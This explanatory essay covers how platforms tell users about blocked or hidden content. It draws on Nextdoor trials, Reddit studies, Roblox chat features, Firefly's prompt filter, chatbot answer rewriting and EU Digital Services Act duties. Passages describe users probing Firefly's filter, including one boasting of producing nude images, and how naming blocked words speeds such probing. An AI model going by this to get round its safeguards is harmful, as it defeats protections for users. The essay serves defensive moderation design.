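*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of hiding alone on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 members analysed in each. In the first trial, which began in 2022, the software hid a comment only after somebody had reported it, by which time many people had read it. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, a year later, the software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them and hid those that scored at least 0.70 on Perspective. Views fell by 95% for offensive posts and about 70% for offensive comments. In both trials, the amount members visited, read and wrote did not differ significantly from the control group, and they wrote no less offensive content.

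The trials divided members by what they would see, not by whether their own posts were hidden. An offensive post from a member of either group disappeared from the feeds of the test group and stayed visible to the control group. The results therefore show that people who see less offensive content don't write less of it. The Facebook study is better evidence of how authors react when their own posts vanish without notice.

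Offensive content was also very rare. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, the average member wrote 0.002 offensive comments, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of that size would be

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or half the average. Offensive comments could have fallen by a quarter without the trial showing it.

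Hiding a message still keeps readers from seeing it, and Grüning and Katsaros point out that it doesn't drive members away. They expect that hiding the message and also telling its author would work better, but neither trial tested that.

In May 2025 Roblox introduced live chat notices that tell players when they have broken a rule and ask them to choose other words next time. Roblox reports that in experiments that year, these notices and time-outs together reduced filtered chat messages by 5% and consequences from abuse reports by 6%. If the filter masks something in 4% of lines, a 5% reduction lowers that to 3.8%.

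Part of the reduction could come from the time-outs themselves, since a player in a time-out sends nothing for the filter to mask, and part from players who found wordings that pass. The second figure is more reassuring about rewording, because other players can still report a disguised insult if they understand it. In its announcement, Roblox doesn't mention how many players took part or for how long, so it is hard to judge how reliable either figure is.

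### Explaining why

Many people don't know why their post was removed. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a moderator removed their post. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason, and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

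People who read guidelines may be more cooperative to begin with, so the survey alone doesn't show that explanations change how people behave. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) linked the explanations in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to what users submitted later and how much of it moderators removed. According to a summary by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations were associated with fewer later violations. Jhaver and colleagues recommend educating users over punishing them.

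Removal itself seems to have a similar effect. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes University of Florida research in which users broke fewer rules after moderators had removed a post. To find out what an explanation adds, an operator therefore has to compare explained removals with unexplained ones, not with posts that stayed up.

The wording of an explanation may also matter. In the 11.8 million Reddit removals that Zhou and colleagues analysed, longer messages were associated with a higher rate of further removals. This association was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account too new to post. Messages that gave reasons were associated with fewer further removals when the violation concerned formatting, which users can easily fix. A warm tone was also associated with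 fewer further removals.

Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble, in which case the length is a result of the bad behaviour, not its cause. Still, a short message is safer for serious violations, since the study found hardly any style of wording that reliably improved behaviour after them. Zhou and colleagues recommend acting on the account instead.

They also found that users complied most often, and were least likely to go quiet, when a bot announced the removal. The researchers suspect that people take a bot's message less personally. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, which rewording can't fix, but the pattern also held for other violations. An operator has no reason to pretend that a person wrote an automatic notice.

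### Naming the blocked word

Users of Adobe's image generator Firefly have been asking for more detail about blocked prompts since March 2023, in a forum thread called *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023). The user who started the thread asked for a word made of colourful teddy plush and learned only that the request was against the guidelines. Changing "plush" to "fur" produced a picture, but not the one the user wanted. Another user reports rephrasing a harmless request about ten times before it passed. A third points out that photographers talk about "shooting" and printers about colours "bleeding", and a fourth asks Adobe to highlight the words that caused the block.

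These are complaints, so they don't show how often Firefly makes mistakes. But some people in the thread rephrased their requests at random because Firefly didn't show which word was blocked. They were probing the filter, and highlighting a single word would have made that unnecessary for most of them.

One user in the thread had less innocent aims, and boasts of having found ways to make Firefly produce nude pictures. Highlighting the blocked word would probably have helped that person only a little, because someone prepared to probe can find one blocked word among 16 in four tests. Naming the word gives away more if a retry limit would have stopped the search after three tests. The operator therefore has to choose the message and the limit together, since a strict limit makes little sense if the message names the blocked word.

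Naming the blocked word in the message works only if one word caused the block. When a classifier made the decision, the message should name the rule instead. For a keyword filter, the message should quote what the user typed, not the list entry that matched, because the entry may be a pattern that covers spellings the user hasn't thought of.

Masking also shows everyone in the chat which word the filter blocks, and they can all watch the sender's next attempt. An operator can instead withhold the message from the others and highlight the word only on the sender's screen. This gives the sender the same information without revealing it to the other players.

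Unlike a word, a score tells users how close they are to passing. Participants in the workshops held by Warner and colleagues worried about how some people would use it. One moderator thought that a score of 80% hateful might please the message's author, who would take it as proof of success. Another imagined users sharing screenshots of their scores. The participants were discussing an imaginary keyboard, but their worries apply to any filter that shows users a score.

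Warner and colleagues therefore suggest showing a single label instead of a percentage, and calling a message "inappropriate" instead of "toxic". The vaguer word gives an abuser less to boast about, but it also gives an honest user less information, which the researchers acknowledge conflicts with the demand for transparency. An operator can mostly avoid this conflict by naming the rule the message broke, as in "This message insults another player". Showing the score as well would help little, because an honest user who sees 0.74 still doesn't know what to change.

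Warner and colleagues also point out that if the recipient knows the sender saw a warning and sent an insult anyway, the insult looks deliberate and may hurt more. This is an argument for blocking serious abuse outright. OpenWeb and Twitter instead left the decision to the sender.

### Rewriting the message

Since March 2026, Roblox has in some cases gone beyond naming the blocked word and reworded the message itself. If a player types "Hurry up!" with an abbreviated swear word in the middle, the other players see "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the text has changed, and the sender also sees what is not allowed. The original message still counts as a violation, so players who keep swearing face the same penalties as before.

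This lets a player who wants to warn a friend about a monster do so in time, with no reason to try a variant. Players who want to swear learn which words the filter caught, much as they would from masking. They may well go on to probe the filter, but they can no longer claim that it is stopping them from playing.

Rephrasing suits rules about how people say things, but it can't do much for rules about what they say. "Add me on Startalk" has no milder version, because the message is pointless without the name. Roblox began by rephrasing only profanity, and only in chat between age-checked players who are in similar age groups or have marked each other as trusted.

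Rewriting a message also attributes words to the sender that they didn't write. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* warns that a government or company could use the same technique to change what people say and show the new version only to others, so that the senders never find out. Roblox's notice to everyone in the chat guards against this. A more cautious design would offer the milder version to the sender, who could then send it or drop it. The extra click is a nuisance in the middle of a game, but it would suit a comment section.

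The best measurements of rewriting come from chatbots. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared two ways of handling a chatbot answer that a filter had flagged. One system blocked the answer and showed a standard notice. The other had a language model rewrite the answer, and blocked the new version only if the same filter flagged it too.

Of 1,250 test conversations, the first system blocked 120. The second blocked three and rewrote 117 answers, all of which human reviewers judged safe and relevant. Both systems let through the same 30 harmful answers, which the filter had not flagged. Rewriting took about half a second on average. On a second, public set of conversations, with a different filter, rewriting reduced the share of blocks from 4.1% to 0.5%.

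Of the 109 rewritten answers the researchers read closely, 72 were still refusals. Unlike the standard notice, these refusals mentioned the user's request and suggested an alternative. Such refusals were scored as useful and generic ones as useless, so better-worded refusals probably account for much of the improvement. An operator without the resources to rewrite answers could get some of the same benefit from a feedback message that mentions the request and suggests an alternative. But the scores reflect labellers' opinions of the answers, and the researchers didn't observe whether users gave up, complied or tried again.

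Some of the rewritten answers about self-harm lost information about where to find help in a crisis when the model toned down the language that had triggered the filter. An operator shouldn't rely on a model to keep this information. The software can add a fixed text with a helpline to every message that follows a block under the self-harm rule.

### The duty to give reasons in the EU

In the European Union, a service may break the law if it blocks a user's content without telling them why. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires services to give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Article 17 of the act covers removing a post, ranking it lower or otherwise making it less visible, and suspending an account or its payments.

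Article 17 applies to hosting services (services that store information for their users) of any size, though Grüning and Katsaros describe this as a duty of large platforms. Small companies are exempt only from some other parts of the act. The duty applies only if the service has an electronic way to contact the user.

The statement has to cover these points:

- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
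- the facts on which it based the decision
- whether software found the content or made the decision
- which law or which of its terms the service relied on, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement must also be clear, and as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, so that the user can make a proper complaint. "You broke our rules" is too vague. "Our software removed this comment because it names another chat app, which rule 4 forbids", with a link for appeals, comes much closer to meeting this requirement. The article doesn't mention scores or thresholds, so an operator can probably keep those private. It is less clear whether the statement must quote the blocked word, but if the whole decision depended on that word, it would be difficult to explain the facts without it.

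Hidden removal, where only the sender still sees the message, fits worst with the act, which requires the service to tell the sender about the removal. Users whose posts were affected in the Nextdoor trials received no notice. In the EU, a service must now give a statement of reasons when it uses the practice tested in those trials because content breaks its terms.

Article 17 applies less clearly to live game chat. The act's hosting rules concern stored content, and some chats store messages only briefly. Blocking a message before anyone sees it might also count as refusing to post it rather than restricting it. An operator with users in the EU should take legal advice before relying on either argument.

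The article makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as thousands of copies of a fake offer posted by automated accounts. Telling the sender why the filter caught them would mainly help the next batch get through. The content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial, so the exception doesn't cover a single honest advertisement or a hundred copies of the same insult. The article makes no exception for users who probe a filter, however persistent they are, so an operator in the EU can't deal with them by withholding the reason for a block.

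### Matching the message to the harm

The operator can't tell from one blocked message what kind of user sent it, but does know which rule the filter applied, and different rules tend to catch different kinds of users. Someone who breaks a formatting rule has nearly always made a mistake. Someone blocked for asking for a child's address may be another child, but the operator has to design the notice for senders who aren't children.

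The table suggests a starting point for each kind of rule. It is based on judgement as much as evidence, since no experiment has compared all these messages. Except for commercial spam, each message should also explain how to report a mistake, and in the EU the user needs access to the full statement of reasons. For users with several confirmed violations, the operator can shorten the message to the rule and how to appeal.

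| Harm | Likely user | What to tell them | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or place | Someone who doesn't know the rule | The rule, the reason and how to correct the post | Nothing |
| Mild swearing | A player in a hurry or a temper | The word, or a milder version of the message | Scores |
| Insults and hatred | Someone who is angry or playing to an audience, or who has quoted an insult to object to it | The rule, in one calm sentence | Scores, counts and anything worth a screenshot |
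| Naming an outside app or giving out one's own phone number | A child who doesn't see the risk | The rule and why it protects them | The list entry or pattern that matched |
| Asking a child for an address or a meeting | Another child, or an adult with bad intentions | The rule only | The word, the score and how the filter recognised the request |
| Self-harm or eating disorders | Someone who may need help | That the message didn't appear, and where to find support | Threats of penalties, and lists of blocked terms |
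| Deceptive mass advertising | An automated account | Nothing, where the exception applies | Everything |
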